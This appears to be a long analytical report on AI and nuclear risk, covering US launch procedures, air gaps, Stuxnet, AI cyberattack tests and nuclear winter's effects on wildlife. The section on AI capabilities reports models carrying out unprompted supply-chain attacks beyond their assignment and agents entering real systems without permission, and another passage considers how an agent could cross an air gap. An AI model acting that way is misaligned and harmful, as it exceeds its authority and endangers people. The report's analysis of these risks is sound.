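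A faster tempo also leaves less time to correct a mistake. For example, if the opponent's leaders need six hours to work out that a strike on a shared radar was a one-off, but the next wave arrives after two, they have to respond before they know. SIPRI expects this pressure to matter most where a state can launch nuclear weapons within minutes, as Russia and the United States can. India normally stores its warheads separately from its launchers, which slows a launch and leaves more time. But India and Pakistan are neighbours, so their missiles would arrive sooner.

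A false report could add to the confusion. Suppose a real strike knocks out a radar that both conventional and nuclear commanders use, and a fake video then shows an enemy general announcing that nuclear missiles are on their way. Officers could normally check the radar and dismiss the video, but the strike has removed one way to check. A fake that would have been believed for minutes in peacetime might be believed long enough to influence a decision, especially if officers already expected an attack. Satellites or a direct call could still expose it.

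AI could also create danger before anyone makes a mistake, because software that helps find mobile missiles and submarines can make a government fear losing its nuclear weapons in a first strike. SIPRI thinks the largest and most varied arsenals will remain fairly secure in the near term because an attacker would have to hit too many hidden or protected targets. Smaller forces, such as those of Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

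SIPRI reports that Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against nuclear-related systems in Russia, namely strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar. Russia's revised doctrine of 2024 included drones among the aerial attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons, but it did not use them in response to these strikes. Such attacks therefore don't automatically lead to nuclear war. However, Russia had less reason to fear being disarmed, because Ukraine has no nuclear weapons and could not have destroyed most of Russia's arsenal. SIPRI acknowledges that AI's effects outside nuclear systems have been studied relatively little.

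### Why neither war became a world war

The war against Iran spread across the Middle East as Iranian drones and missiles hit American bases there. One drone killed six US soldiers in Kuwait on 1 March. Army investigators described the opening attacks as the most intense sustained air assault on American forces since the Second World War, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike*. Iran was already retaliating for the war as a whole, so it is hard to tell whether the deaths in Minab added to its response.

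The fighting did not become a direct war between great powers. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so it could not have responded to the destruction of a base with a nuclear strike. For the war to become a world war, another great power would have had to join the fighting against the United States. Its leaders would still have had to make that political choice, however fast the targeting was. The reporting on AI in the war does not cover why Russia and China stayed out, so we can't tell from it how close either came to joining.

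India and Pakistan are a harder test because both have nuclear weapons. False reports were circulating during India's strikes on the Pakistani bases, yet both governments kept the conflict limited. On 10 May, senior officers of the two armies agreed by telephone to stop firing. Trump claimed credit for the ceasefire, but India insisted that the two countries had arranged it themselves. The call shows that they could still communicate after four days of fighting, but not whether they corrected any misunderstanding about the strikes.

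Having time to check helped expose the Chaudhry video, but it is unclear whether it helped military commanders. A fact-check appeared on 9 May, which was quick for journalism, but the fighting was already in its third day. Commanders had other sources and may have dismissed the video at once. Without their records, outsiders cannot tell whether careful checking prevented a worse response or the video never reached anyone who was deciding how to respond.

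Two wars are also too few to show that the danger is small. If each had carried a 10% chance of becoming a nuclear or world war, the chance that neither did would still have been 81%. The News' *Nuclear disarmament era in reverse*, a summary of SIPRI's findings, describes rapid and unexpected escalation between India and Pakistan as a continuing concern.

SIPRI recommends training people to challenge AI's recommendations, checking information against several sources, and using hotlines and advance notifications between rivals. Minab is a good argument for checking several sources, because the analysts' observations from 2019 could have shown that the database was wrong. Hotlines help only if leaders are willing to use them. According to 72news.ru, in November 2026 Trump was considering new strikes on Iran and had forbidden his vice-president, JD Vance, to make diplomatic approaches to Tehran.

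## How far US nuclear missiles are isolated from computer networks

Bad intelligence and fake videos can start a war only by misleading people, but an AI agent that seized control of a nuclear missile could start one directly, as a computer nearly does in the 1983 film *WarGames*. According to Hays, Ronald Reagan reportedly watched the film and asked his advisers about cyber vulnerabilities in American nuclear systems. Taking control of a real missile would be much harder than the film suggests, because a launch requires several people in different places and the equipment is largely cut off from the internet. That isolation gives much less protection to the warnings and messages people use to decide whether to launch.

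The Minuteman III is the best-documented case. It is the only land-based intercontinental missile the United States deploys, with about 400 in underground silos on and around the Great Plains.

### How a launch order reaches a Minuteman III

*All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces the path of an order from the president to the silo. It draws on public documents and interviews with former officials, including Robert Kehler, a retired general who led Strategic Command.

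1. Identification. The president reads out a code from a plastic card, known as the biscuit, to officers at a command centre, usually the one in the Pentagon. A machine at the National Security Agency reportedly generates a new code every day.
2. The message. The officers turn the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters. It contains the chosen plan, the launch time, codes that prove the order is genuine and codes that unlock the weapons. They could send it within a minute.
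3. Checking. In each underground launch centre, two officers open a locked safe, take out a sealed card and compare its codes with those in the message.
4. Preparation. The officers enter the number of the plan, which gives the missiles their targets, and unlock the missiles. In peacetime the targets are in the open ocean.
5. The vote. A squadron has 50 missiles and five launch centres. At the set time, the two officers in each centre turn their keys together, which counts as one vote. Two votes launch the missiles.

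The missiles could leave their silos as little as two minutes after the crews receive the order, and nobody can recall or disarm them in flight.

The codes on the president's card identify the president, but they don't unlock or launch anything. Bill Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months, and the FBI recovered Reagan's from a hospital bin after the 1981 attempt on his life. Anyone who found the card would still have had to convince the command centre that a launch order came from the president.

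People have to read the card, open the safes, compare the codes and turn the keys themselves. To launch a squadron's missiles, at least four officers, in two crews at separate places, must turn keys. For all nine squadrons, that makes 36 of the 90 officers on duty. Requiring two crews protects against one rogue or deceived crew, but not against a false order that looks genuine to everybody, because all five crews in a squadron check the same message. And because two crews are enough, the missiles would still launch if the other three refused.

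An intruder would also need the unlock codes. According to Hays, specialists believe that only the highest levels of command hold them and that crews receive them as part of a genuine order. He also describes a "split-knowledge" rule, under which no single person knows enough to complete the critical steps. The details of modern weapon locks are secret, so outsiders cannot judge how well the locks would withstand an electronic attack.

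Most of the links in this chain are separate from the internet. Buried cables connect the launch centres with the silos, and orders arrive over dedicated military networks, satellites and radio. Knight-Boyle writes that this separation made the older parts of NC3 largely invulnerable to cyberattack. Radio is a partial exception because anyone with a strong enough transmitter can broadcast on the same frequency, but the codes protect orders sent this way.

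The keys are a rule about how people launch missiles, not a physical barrier inside each missile. A Navy aircraft, the E-6B, can launch Minuteman missiles by radio if the underground centres are out of action. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, wrote in *Why Our Nuclear Weapons Can Be Hacked*, a 2017 article for The New York Times, that the missiles respond to a short stream of computer code, whatever its source. An intruder who could send the right code over the right link would not need anyone to turn a key. Preventing an unauthorised launch therefore depends as much on keeping the codes secret and the links isolated as it does on the officers.

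### Submarines and other countries' missiles

A submarine on patrol is more isolated than a silo, because it stays submerged and its very-low-frequency radio carries only short messages. The captain and the executive officer open a safe to get the key for firing the missiles, and a launch reportedly takes four people. Knight-Boyle estimates that the missiles would be ready about 15 minutes after the order.

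The transmitters on shore are easier to reach. Blair reported, from interviews with military officials, that in the mid-1990s the Pentagon had found a weakness that could have let outsiders take control of a naval radio transmitter in Maine. The Navy used the transmitter to send launch orders to submarines in the Atlantic. He wrote that the Navy then changed its procedures so that crews would not accept an unexpected launch order unless a second source confirmed it. The account rests on unnamed officials, but the remedy makes sense, because a second source protects the crew from a false order even if an intruder has broken into the first.

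Submarines also lose their isolation when they return to port. In *Hacking UK Trident* (2017), Abaimov and Ingram argue that an attacker could introduce harmful software into British submarines while they were being built or maintained. British captains also carry sealed letters in which the prime minister tells them what to do if they lose all contact with the government. A network attack can't alter a letter in a safe, but a captain might follow its instructions in the mistaken belief that the government no longer exists. Hays found no public evidence that American submarines carry anything similar.

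Far less is public about the other nuclear-armed states, and the American safeguards are poor evidence of how well those states' missiles are protected. When Kehler was asked at a 2013 Senate hearing whether Russia and China could prevent a cyberattack from launching one of their missiles, he said he didn't know. Shanahan writes that in some other countries the line between nuclear command and the systems around it is even more blurred than in the United States.

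### What an air gap stops

An air gap stops anyone from reaching a computer through an outside network, so an attacker on another continent cannot explore the system, try passwords or send it commands. This is a strong defence against an AI agent, which has to reach a system before it can act on it.

An isolated computer still needs repairs, spare parts and new software. Technicians connect testing equipment to it, staff carry files to it on removable drives, and suppliers deliver components that somebody else has programmed. Any of these can bring in harmful software, whether or not the person carrying it knows. An insider with permission to use the system already has direct access to it.

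The best-known case is Stuxnet, a harmful program that security researchers discovered in 2010. It had already reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, which had no internet connection. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 of the plant's roughly 9,000 centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Many experts and journalists attribute the attack to the United States and Israel, which have not officially admitted it.

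The Natanz attack also shows how the operators of an isolated system can be deceived. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) describes how the control room's displays continued to look normal while the program interfered with the machines, so the operators did not know what was wrong.

However, whoever built Stuxnet needed detailed knowledge of the equipment at one particular plant. Langner doubted that anyone without the resources of a state could have obtained and used that knowledge. Stuxnet damaged centrifuges over many months and did not need to imitate a valid order from a president. Causing a missile launch would therefore require much more than getting harmful software across an air gap.

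The other leading case was a breach of US military networks. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) that an infected flash drive had been inserted into a military laptop in the Middle East in 2008. The infection spread undetected through Central Command's classified and unclassified networks. Lynn called it the most significant breach of US military computers ever, and the Pentagon temporarily banned removable drives. He did not report any effect on nuclear forces, but the breach shows that malware can reach a secret network separated from the internet if people carry drives between the two.

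Rare mistakes add up when the same routine happens thousands of times. Suppose technicians visit each of the 45 Minuteman launch centres once a week, and each visit has a 1 in 100,000 chance of bringing in harmful software. These figures are invented. There would be 2,340 visits a year, and the chance of at least one infection would be

1 − (1 − 0.00001)²³⁴⁰ ≈ 2.3%.

Over 30 years, the chance of an infection would be about 50%. Most infections would probably do nothing, because software written for ordinary computers would not run on the missile equipment. Checking every device brought in is still as important as having no cable connection to outside networks.

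An air gap also creates a difficulty specific to AI, because the most capable language models run on large computers in data centres, and an agent that loses its connection to the model stops working. No launch computer from the Minuteman era could run such a model. To act beyond an air gap, an agent would have to prepare an ordinary program that works unattended, as Stuxnet did. The agent could not see what was happening there or correct its mistakes.

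Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop suggested using air gaps to stop AI agents from spreading into other systems. Someone also raised the possibility that an agent could take over and prevent a launch. A government that relies on deterrence would want to rule that out just as firmly.

### The day 50 missiles lost contact

On 23 October 2010, the launch crews of a squadron at F.E. Warren Air Force Base in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 of their missiles, a ninth of the American land-based force at the time. In Blair's account, the missiles disappeared from the monitors for nearly an hour, during which the crews could not have launched them or known whether someone else was trying to launch them.

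The Air Force traced the problem to a badly installed circuit card in an underground computer and found no sign of an attack. An administration official told Marc Ambinder of The Atlantic that the president's ability to control the nuclear forces had not decreased (*Failure Shuts Down Squadron of Nuclear Missiles*, 2010). The official's statement is compatible with Blair's account if the E-6B could still have launched the missiles from the air.

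The failure was dangerous mainly because the crews didn't know its cause. There was no crisis that Saturday, so they could wait for engineers to find the faulty card. During a crisis, the loss of 50 missiles might have looked like the first move in an attack. The Congressional Research Service reports that American officials consider an attack on NC3 highly escalatory, so mistaking a fault for one could have serious consequences.

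Barack Obama ordered a wider search for weaknesses, according to Blair. Officials told Blair that investigators had found internet connections at the Minuteman silos through which hackers could have shut down the missiles' guidance systems, and that repairs would have taken days or weeks. If this is right, the missiles were less isolated than their reputation suggested, at least for a time. The claim is hard to check because Blair did not name the officials. It also concerns disabling missiles, which is much easier than launching them because an intruder would not need launch codes.

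### Old equipment and its replacements

The equipment's age has helped protect it. In *Federal Agencies Need to Address Aging Legacy Systems* (2016), the Government Accountability Office reported that a system for coordinating nuclear forces still ran on a 1970s IBM computer and eight-inch floppy disks. The Air Force replaced the disks with modern digital storage in 2019. Lieutenant Colonel Jason Rossi, whose squadron ran the system, told the defence publication C4ISRNET that "you can't hack something that doesn't have an IP address". An IP address identifies a computer on a network, so a system without one can't be hacked remotely, but malware still damaged equipment at Iran's Natanz nuclear site, which was not connected to the internet.

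New storage doesn't connect a computer to a network, but the larger changes are still to come. The Congressional Research Service cites an official estimate of $946 billion over ten years to operate and modernise American nuclear forces. Its primer on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) gives $154 billion for that part. Hays sees a growing risk where old systems meet new digital ones. Software there has to translate between them, and an attacker could corrupt, imitate or overload it.

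Audits of other modern weapons give reason for concern. In *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), GAO reported that between 2012 and 2017, military testers found critical vulnerabilities in nearly all the weapon systems under development that they tested. In one case, two testers gained access within an hour and full control within a day. One programme had fixed only one of the 20 weaknesses that an earlier test had found. GAO also warned that attackers could use removable media to get into air-gapped systems.

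GAO did not name the systems, so the public cannot tell whether any of them were nuclear. The findings are more relevant to the digital equipment now on order than to Minuteman electronics from the last century. They also cover only tests up to 2017, and the military may have improved its security since.

Recent audits of nuclear modernisation have dealt more with cost and delay. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) identified potential cost and schedule problems in some nuclear command, control and communications programmes in its June 2025 annual assessment. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (September 2025) examines Sentinel, the planned replacement for the Minuteman III missiles and their launch centres and communications. Sentinel's estimated cost had risen by 81% to about $141 billion. The delays may force the Air Force to keep some Minuteman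 missiles until 2050, 14 years longer than planned, although parts are ageing and some are hard to replace.

Delaying Sentinel has mixed effects on security because the old equipment stays isolated for longer but also needs more repairs, each of which brings people and parts into contact with it. The Air Force will have to run the old and new systems side by side during the change, which will create more of the connections that worry Hays. The published findings don't show whether an attacker could break into Sentinel.

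In the defence act for fiscal 2022, Congress ordered a fail-safe review that was to cover cyber risks. Two years later it required a plan for defending nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) against specific cyber threats. These measures address the right problem, but outsiders cannot see how many weaknesses the military has fixed.

### What AI could do on computer networks by late 2026

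AI agents have become much better at breaking into computer networks, at least in simulations. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert an estimated 14 hours or so. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compares seven models given the same amount of computation. GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 9.8. Two months later, the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts.

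The institute also simulated an industrial control system, which is closer to the equipment in a missile field than an office network is. The best models in the same study completed fewer than two of its seven steps on average. But models had also seemed far from completing the company network shortly before one did, so the industrial control result is weak evidence of what models could do by the autumn.

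A later test is more relevant to air gaps because it involved supply-chain attacks, which are one way to cross them. These attacks reach a target through something it trusts, such as a supplier's software. The institute gave an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a task in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unprompted supply-chain attack on targets outside its assignment, The Next Web reported in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The rate for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol was 6.3%.

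OpenAI (2026) announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest in its safety framework. The framework's 2025 edition rates a model Critical if it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The rating is OpenAI's own judgement. The public version of Astra refuses advanced cyber requests.

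Agents from OpenAI and Anthropic also entered real organisations' systems without permission during security tests in 2026, according to OpenAI's incident report on Hugging Face and Anadolu Agency's report on Anthropic's disclosure.

None of these tests targeted nuclear systems. The simulated company network had no defenders watching for intruders, and its software resembled what businesses use, which is well covered in models' training data. Minuteman equipment is old, specialised and partly secret, so an agent that can find flaws in common software might have no useful information about it. This protection will weaken if the military builds new command systems from commercial software and components, which are much better covered in the training data.

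AI could matter sooner by helping people who already have some access. Developing Stuxnet required specialists who understood both computer networks and centrifuges. If a model could supply part of that expertise, a smaller group might attempt a similar attack on a less protected target. The group would still need accurate information about the equipment and a way to get the program into the target's systems.

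### Launching a missile and other kinds of interference

Isolation protects against some kinds of interference much better than others.

| What an intruder might do | How much isolation helps | What else stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Launch a missile | A great deal | Secret codes, weapon locks and several officers |
| Cut communications | Partly | Alternative radios, satellites and aircraft |
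| Corrupt a warning | Partly | Comparison of different kinds of sensor |
| Deceive the people in charge | Little | Human judgement and time to check |

A remote launch is the least plausible of the four scenarios. An AI agent would have to get into isolated equipment, understand how it works and obtain the launch codes. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this. Insiders and suppliers are a greater danger to the launch equipment, and an AI model can give them skills more easily than access.

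Cutting communications would be easier because the intruder only has to stop something from working. At F.E. Warren, a single badly installed card cut communications. The United States keeps many separate links so that an order can still get through, but these are also entangled with conventional systems. Hays notes that the satellites built to carry nuclear orders mostly carry conventional traffic, so an intruder targeting that traffic might disrupt nuclear command unintentionally. Losing communications could be worse in a system like Perimeter, where lost contact with the leadership may have been one of the conditions for a launch.

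A warning system cannot be completely isolated, because it must receive information from satellites and radars around the world. Its computers can also fail without an intruder, as they did in June 1980 because of a faulty chip. Hays notes that the main warning satellites have gone through a strict certification for nuclear use, but the military is now adding data from larger satellite networks that have not. He asks how much weight officers should give those data. If an agent corrupted one commercial satellite network, a radar that does not depend on that network would be a better safeguard than an air gap around the missiles.

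Launch crews cannot correct a mistake made by their superiors. Knight-Boyle explains that officers underground would have almost no information about why an order had come or whether an attack was under way, so they would have to trust that their superiors had done their jobs. Their codes confirm only that the order came from the proper authority. If a false warning or an invented intelligence report persuaded the president to launch, the codes would still match and the locks would still open.

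A wrong message can also take a long time to correct. In January 2018, an employee of Hawaii's emergency agency mistakenly sent residents an alert about an incoming ballistic missile. The military confirmed that it had detected no missile, but the agency took 38 minutes to send a text message withdrawing the alert, longer than a missile from Russia would take to arrive. Knight-Boyle asks whether people would have assumed a mistake if the alert had come during a crisis, or suspected that an enemy had sabotaged the real warning system.

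## What a world war would do to plants and animals

If a false warning or an outdated database entry led to a world war, the harm to wild species would depend on how people fought it, not on what started it. Conventional wars kill many animals but have rarely wiped out a species. Nuclear war could be far worse, because soot from burning cities might darken and cool places far from the fighting. Scientists are uncertain how much worse it would be, mainly because they disagree about the fires.

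### Wildlife in conventional wars

The best evidence comes from Africa. In *Warfare and wildlife declines in Africa's protected areas* (2018), the ecologists Joshua Daskin and Robert Pringle studied how 253 populations of large plant-eating mammals, from antelopes to elephants, changed in 126 protected areas between 1946 and 2010. They found that populations were stable in peacetime but shrank where there was as little as one year of conflict every two to five decades. Where conflict was frequent, nearly all populations declined. The number of people killed had no detectable effect on the declines.

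Fighting itself probably kills few of the animals lost in a war. Daskin explains in Princeton University's *The ecological costs of war in Africa* (2018) that most of the damage seems to occur because war weakens the institutions that protect wildlife. Rangers stop patrolling, and soldiers and hungry civilians hunt for meat and ivory. *Resource Wars and Conflict Ivory* (Beyers, Hart and colleagues, 2011) found that elephant numbers in one forest reserve in the Democratic Republic of Congo fell by nearly half around the time of the civil war.

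War also usually damages the places where animals live. *Ecological Effects of Warfare on Wildlife* (Daskin and Pringle, 2022) cites an analysis that found tropical forests disappeared two to four times as fast in conflict areas as in peaceful ones, although it did not allow for differences in population density. But conflict can also protect habitat, for example by keeping people out. The demilitarised zone between North and South Korea shelters rare cranes and bears. In Colombia, armed groups made people leave some forest standing so that the groups could use it as cover. Fires in protected areas that rebels had held rose by 600% from 2017 to 2018, after the peace agreement.

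Gorongosa National Park in Mozambique lost more than 90% of its large herbivores during the civil war of 1977–1992. Elephants, buffalo, hippos, wildebeest and zebras survived in small numbers, and by 2018 the park's wildlife had recovered to 80% of its pre-war abundance. Several predator species, however, vanished from the park. Predators are scarce to begin with, because a thousand kilograms of prey supports only about 15 kilograms of carnivores. Conservationists had to bring in replacements from other parts of Africa, which was possible only because those species had survived there.

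This is why local collapse seldom becomes global extinction. Suppose a species lives in ten separate places and a war has a 50% chance of wiping it out in each. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of losing it everywhere is

0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.1%.

If a disaster has a 50% chance of destroying a species' population in each of ten places, a species that lives in only one of them has a 50% chance of extinction. A species that lives in all ten faces the same risk if a single disaster either destroys every population or spares them all. Conventional wars mostly do local damage, while a severe nuclear winter would be closer to a single disaster that affects all ten places.

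Some species and subspecies lived in only one place when war reached it. Conflict in the 1990s left the last wild northern white rhinos unprotected from poachers, and the two survivors, both female, live in captivity in Kenya. During the Second World War, starving Japanese soldiers ate the Wake Island rail, a flightless bird, to extinction, according to WhoWhatWhy's *10 Ways War Harms Wildlife*. The brown tree snake probably reached Guam in military cargo soon after that war. It wiped out most of the island's native forest birds, including a flycatcher found nowhere else.

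Counts of species that a war has "affected" are a poor guide to extinctions. A year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, IFAW (2023), an animal welfare group, cited government figures of 600 affected animal species and 750 affected species of plants and mushrooms. Those species had lost habitat or individuals but had not necessarily become rarer worldwide. A conventional world war would probably cause some extinctions, mainly on islands and among large mammals that are already rare. Nothing in the historical record suggests losses near 10% of all species.

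### From burning cities to soot

The heat of a nuclear explosion ignites materials kilometres away, and the blast wrecks buildings, which can start more fires in the rubble. If there is enough to burn, the fires may merge into a firestorm, a single fire with a powerful column of hot air rising from its centre.

The smoke contains black carbon, or soot, which absorbs sunlight strongly. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks. The stratosphere lies above the rain, so soot that gets that high can stay for years. Soot can also climb further as sunlight heats it, because it warms the surrounding air, which rises, lifting the soot with it. In August 2017, smoke from a forest fire in British Columbia rose from about 12 kilometres to above 20 within a few weeks.

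Scientists measure this soot in teragrams (Tg), each equal to a million tonnes. The amount that reaches the stratosphere is a product of six factors:

soot in the stratosphere = number of weapons × area burned per weapon × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel burned × share of the soot that reaches the stratosphere

As an invented example, suppose 100 weapons each burn 12.5 square kilometres of city, with 250,000 tonnes of fuel per square kilometre. If 80% of the fuel burns, 2.5% of what burns becomes soot and 80% of the soot reaches the stratosphere, the total is

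100 × 12.5 × 250,000 × 0.8 × 0.025 × 0.8 = 5 million tonnes, or 5 Tg.

Halving three of the factors, such as the fuel, the soot per unit of fuel and the share that reaches the stratosphere, cuts the result to an eighth, or about 0.6 Tg. Doubling the first two factors and the fuel raises it eightfold, to 40 Tg. Scientists can therefore disagree modestly about each step and still reach very different conclusions about the climate.

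### How cold and dark it could get

Most of the research is on two scenarios. The smaller is a regional war in which 100 Hiroshima-size bombs hit cities, which Alan Robock and colleagues modelled in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*. Later researchers have treated this as a war between India and Pakistan. The larger is a war between the United States and Russia, which Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019) simulated in *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia*.

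| | India and Pakistan | United States and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons | 100, of 15 kilotons each | 4,400, of 100 kilotons each |
| Soot | 5 Tg | 150 Tg |
| Global cooling | About 1 to 1.5 °C | 9.5 °C one year after the war |
| Duration | About a decade | Sunlight back to normal after about 10 years; slight cooling for up to 15 |
| Largest fall in plant growth at sea | 3% | 37% |

In the larger scenario, soot covers much of the Northern Hemisphere within a week and starts to reach the Southern Hemisphere after two weeks. For the first six months, the Earth's surface gets only 30–40% of its normal sunlight. Summer temperatures fall below freezing across much of the Northern Hemisphere. At the height of the last ice age, the planet was about 5 °C colder than now, but that cooling took thousands of years, which gave species time to move.

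Coupe and colleagues compared their results with an older simulation of the same war. The older model kept every soot particle at the same small size, while the newer one let particles stick together, so they grew heavier and fell out of the stratosphere sooner. After ten years, the newer model had less than 2 Tg of soot left, compared with 19 Tg in the older one. The newer model was still colder for the first few years because its soot blocked more light.

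The two models therefore agree that 150 Tg of soot high in the atmosphere would be disastrous. The researchers chose the amount of soot and its starting height, so the models are not independent evidence that a war would put it there. The scenario also assumes a very large war. Its 4,400 weapons are more than the 4,012 warheads that all nine nuclear-armed states had on missiles or at bomber bases in January 2026, so the two countries would have to bring some out of storage and deliver them. If 2,000 weapons produced soot at the same rate, the total would be about 68 Tg. The cooling would probably fall by less than half, because adding soot blocks less additional light once most of the light is already blocked.

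The soot would also damage the ozone layer. In the larger scenario, it heats the part of the stratosphere that holds most of the ozone by more than 100 °C for about three years, and that much heat destroys ozone. More ultraviolet light would then reach the ground and the sea surface. Thick smoke would block much of that light at first, so the worst exposure might come as the sky cleared, when surviving plants and animals were beginning to recover. Coupe and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out some of the chemistry that determines how much ozone would be lost.

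### The dispute over the fires

By contrast, scientists at Los Alamos, a US laboratory that designs nuclear weapons, found that the India–Pakistan scenario would cause small, short-lived temperature changes, mostly around the Arctic, and no nuclear winter. Their paper, *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (Reisner et al., 2018), simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, and then the effects on the climate. According to Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019), the Los Alamos team accepted that the fires would produce about 4 million tonnes of carbon but found that it wouldn't stay in the air.

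The amount of smoke was therefore close to the other group's 5 Tg. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) explains that the two groups disagree about the source of the soot and the kind of fire an explosion would start in a crowded city. A firestorm could carry soot to the edge of the stratosphere, but a fire that spreads with the wind might leave most of it low enough for rain to remove.

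Robock and colleagues objected that the Los Alamos team had simulated a sparsely built area with too little fuel for a firestorm. The team defended its work in *Reply to comment by Robock et al.* (Reisner and colleagues, 2019). The objection is serious because the cities that an Indian or Pakistani commander might target are among the most crowded in the world. But dense building doesn't guarantee a firestorm. In 1945, the Hiroshima bomb caused one, but the more powerful Nagasaki bomb didn't.

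Scientists at Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, then tested how much the fuel matters. In *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020), they simulated individual smoke plumes and fed the soot into a global climate model. ZME Science reports that fires in dense urban areas would cool the planet by 1 to 1.5 °C, while fires in suburbs would have little or no effect. Both sides could therefore be right about the fires they simulated, but it is still unclear which kind a real war would produce.

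In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) sees institutional interests behind the disagreement. University scientists have tended to find severe cooling, which suggests that even a successful first strike would ruin the attacker. Scientists at the weapons laboratories have tended to play down the danger, and their employers benefit from spending on nuclear weapons. Ross may be right about the incentives, but they aren't evidence about how a city burns. The Livermore result also doesn't fit the pattern, since it came from a weapons laboratory and supports the possibility of significant cooling.

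The Los Alamos result can't simply be extended to a war between the United States and Russia. That war would involve 44 times as many weapons, each almost seven times as powerful. Even if only a tenth of the estimated 150 Tg reached the stratosphere, that would be 15 Tg, three times the amount in the regional scenario.

### What the National Academies concluded

In the defence act for fiscal 2021, Congress asked for an independent review of the evidence. The National Academies' resulting report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), covers everything from the choice of targets to the effects on food supplies. It proposes four scenarios for future research, all in the Northern Hemisphere: a war between major powers with 2,000 warheads, a smaller one with 400, a regional war with 150, and a single explosion. The committee assumed that a country would use about half its stockpile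 and keep the rest to deter others.

The committee did no modelling and did not attach an outcome to any scenario, so its report doesn't estimate how much the 2,000-warhead war would cool the climate or how many species would die. This was reasonable for a review of the science. The National Academies regard the climate as relatively well understood, but they know much less about how people would use the weapons, how cities would burn and how ecosystems would respond, and the uncertainty grows with each step. Even so, a wide range of estimates would have been more useful to a government that has to plan now.

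The review's terms also excluded radioactive fallout, which would harm wildlife most near the explosions and downwind of them. Contamination doesn't necessarily rid an area of wildlife. The abandoned land around the Chernobyl nuclear plant has large populations of wolves, elk and wild boar, although researchers still dispute how much the contamination harms birds and insects there. Many nuclear explosions would spread radiation differently from one damaged reactor, and the committee's findings don't show how much harm this would add to the effects of the cold.

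In December 2024, the UN General Assembly voted to set up an international panel of 21 scientists. Their report, due in 2027, will be the UN's first study of the effects of nuclear war since 1988. *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), lists ecosystems and radiological effects in the panel's mandate, so the panel can cover the fallout that the American committee had to leave out. The panel could help most by getting the university and weapons-laboratory scientists to simulate the same city fire in their different models, which would show whether they disagree about the fuel or the physics.

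### Effects on land and at sea

On land, the cold would damage northern forests most, where low temperatures already limit growth. The effect on dry regions is harder to predict because they would get less rain, but less water would evaporate from the soil, which might partly make up for it. The National Academies' committee expects some species to disappear locally and others to shift their ranges or move into abandoned farmland. It calls the effects on biodiversity highly uncertain and gives no estimate of global extinctions.

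The oceans would first become darker. In the worst cases, plankton, the drifting organisms at the base of most marine food chains, would lose as much as half their light. Cold surface water would sink and mix with deeper water, which would temporarily raise nutrient levels at the surface by about 30% and might favour larger kinds of plankton. Changes in the water's chemistry would make it harder for corals to build their skeletons. In the largest war, modelled plant growth in the sea falls by 37%, while crop production on land falls by around 90%, perhaps because the sea cools much more slowly than the land.

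Some regions would suffer far less than others. When several of the scientists behind the 150 Tg simulation later modelled crops, wheat yields in Australia either rose or fell only slightly. If farmland there could stay productive, some wild plants and animals could probably survive there too. In the earlier example of ten separate places, a nuclear winter would hit all ten at once but not equally hard. Species found only in the far north, or in tropical forests that never have frost, would be in more danger than those with populations on several continents.

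People could do as much harm as the cold. The committee warns that farmers might clear more forest in warmer countries to replace lost harvests. Hunting could do even more harm, because a nuclear winter could leave billions of people hungry for years. In Africa, populations of large mammals shrank even where conflict was only occasional. The climate simulations don't include hunting. But if famine and the fighting killed much of the human population, abandoned farmland would give surviving species more room.

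Biologists have little evidence of how sudden, severe cooling would affect species. Most of their models deal with gradual warming, and reversing them doesn't show what a sudden freeze would do, because a species that could adapt or move over a century might not have time to do either in one summer. Large volcanic eruptions cool the planet suddenly, but none in recorded history has cooled it by close to 9.5 °C.

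### Kaiho's estimates of species lost

Few researchers have estimated how many species would go extinct, but the palaeontologist Kunio Kaiho has. The table shows his estimates of the share of animal species lost by 2500. A minor nuclear war means one like a war between India and Pakistan, and a major one means a war between the United States and Russia. In the likely case, people reduce emissions, pollution and deforestation over the next few decades, and in the worst case they don't. Kaiho gives no average for a minor war in the worst case, so that figure comes from the midpoints of his ranges for land and sea.

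| | No nuclear war | Minor nuclear war | Major nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likely case | 12–14% | 17–19% | 28–31% |
| Worst case | 23–33% | About 32–38% | 43–51% |

In the likely case, a major war adds 16 or 17 percentage points and a minor war adds 5. Every total is above 10%, Kaiho's lowest threshold for a mass extinction, but below the 60% he requires for a major mass extinction.

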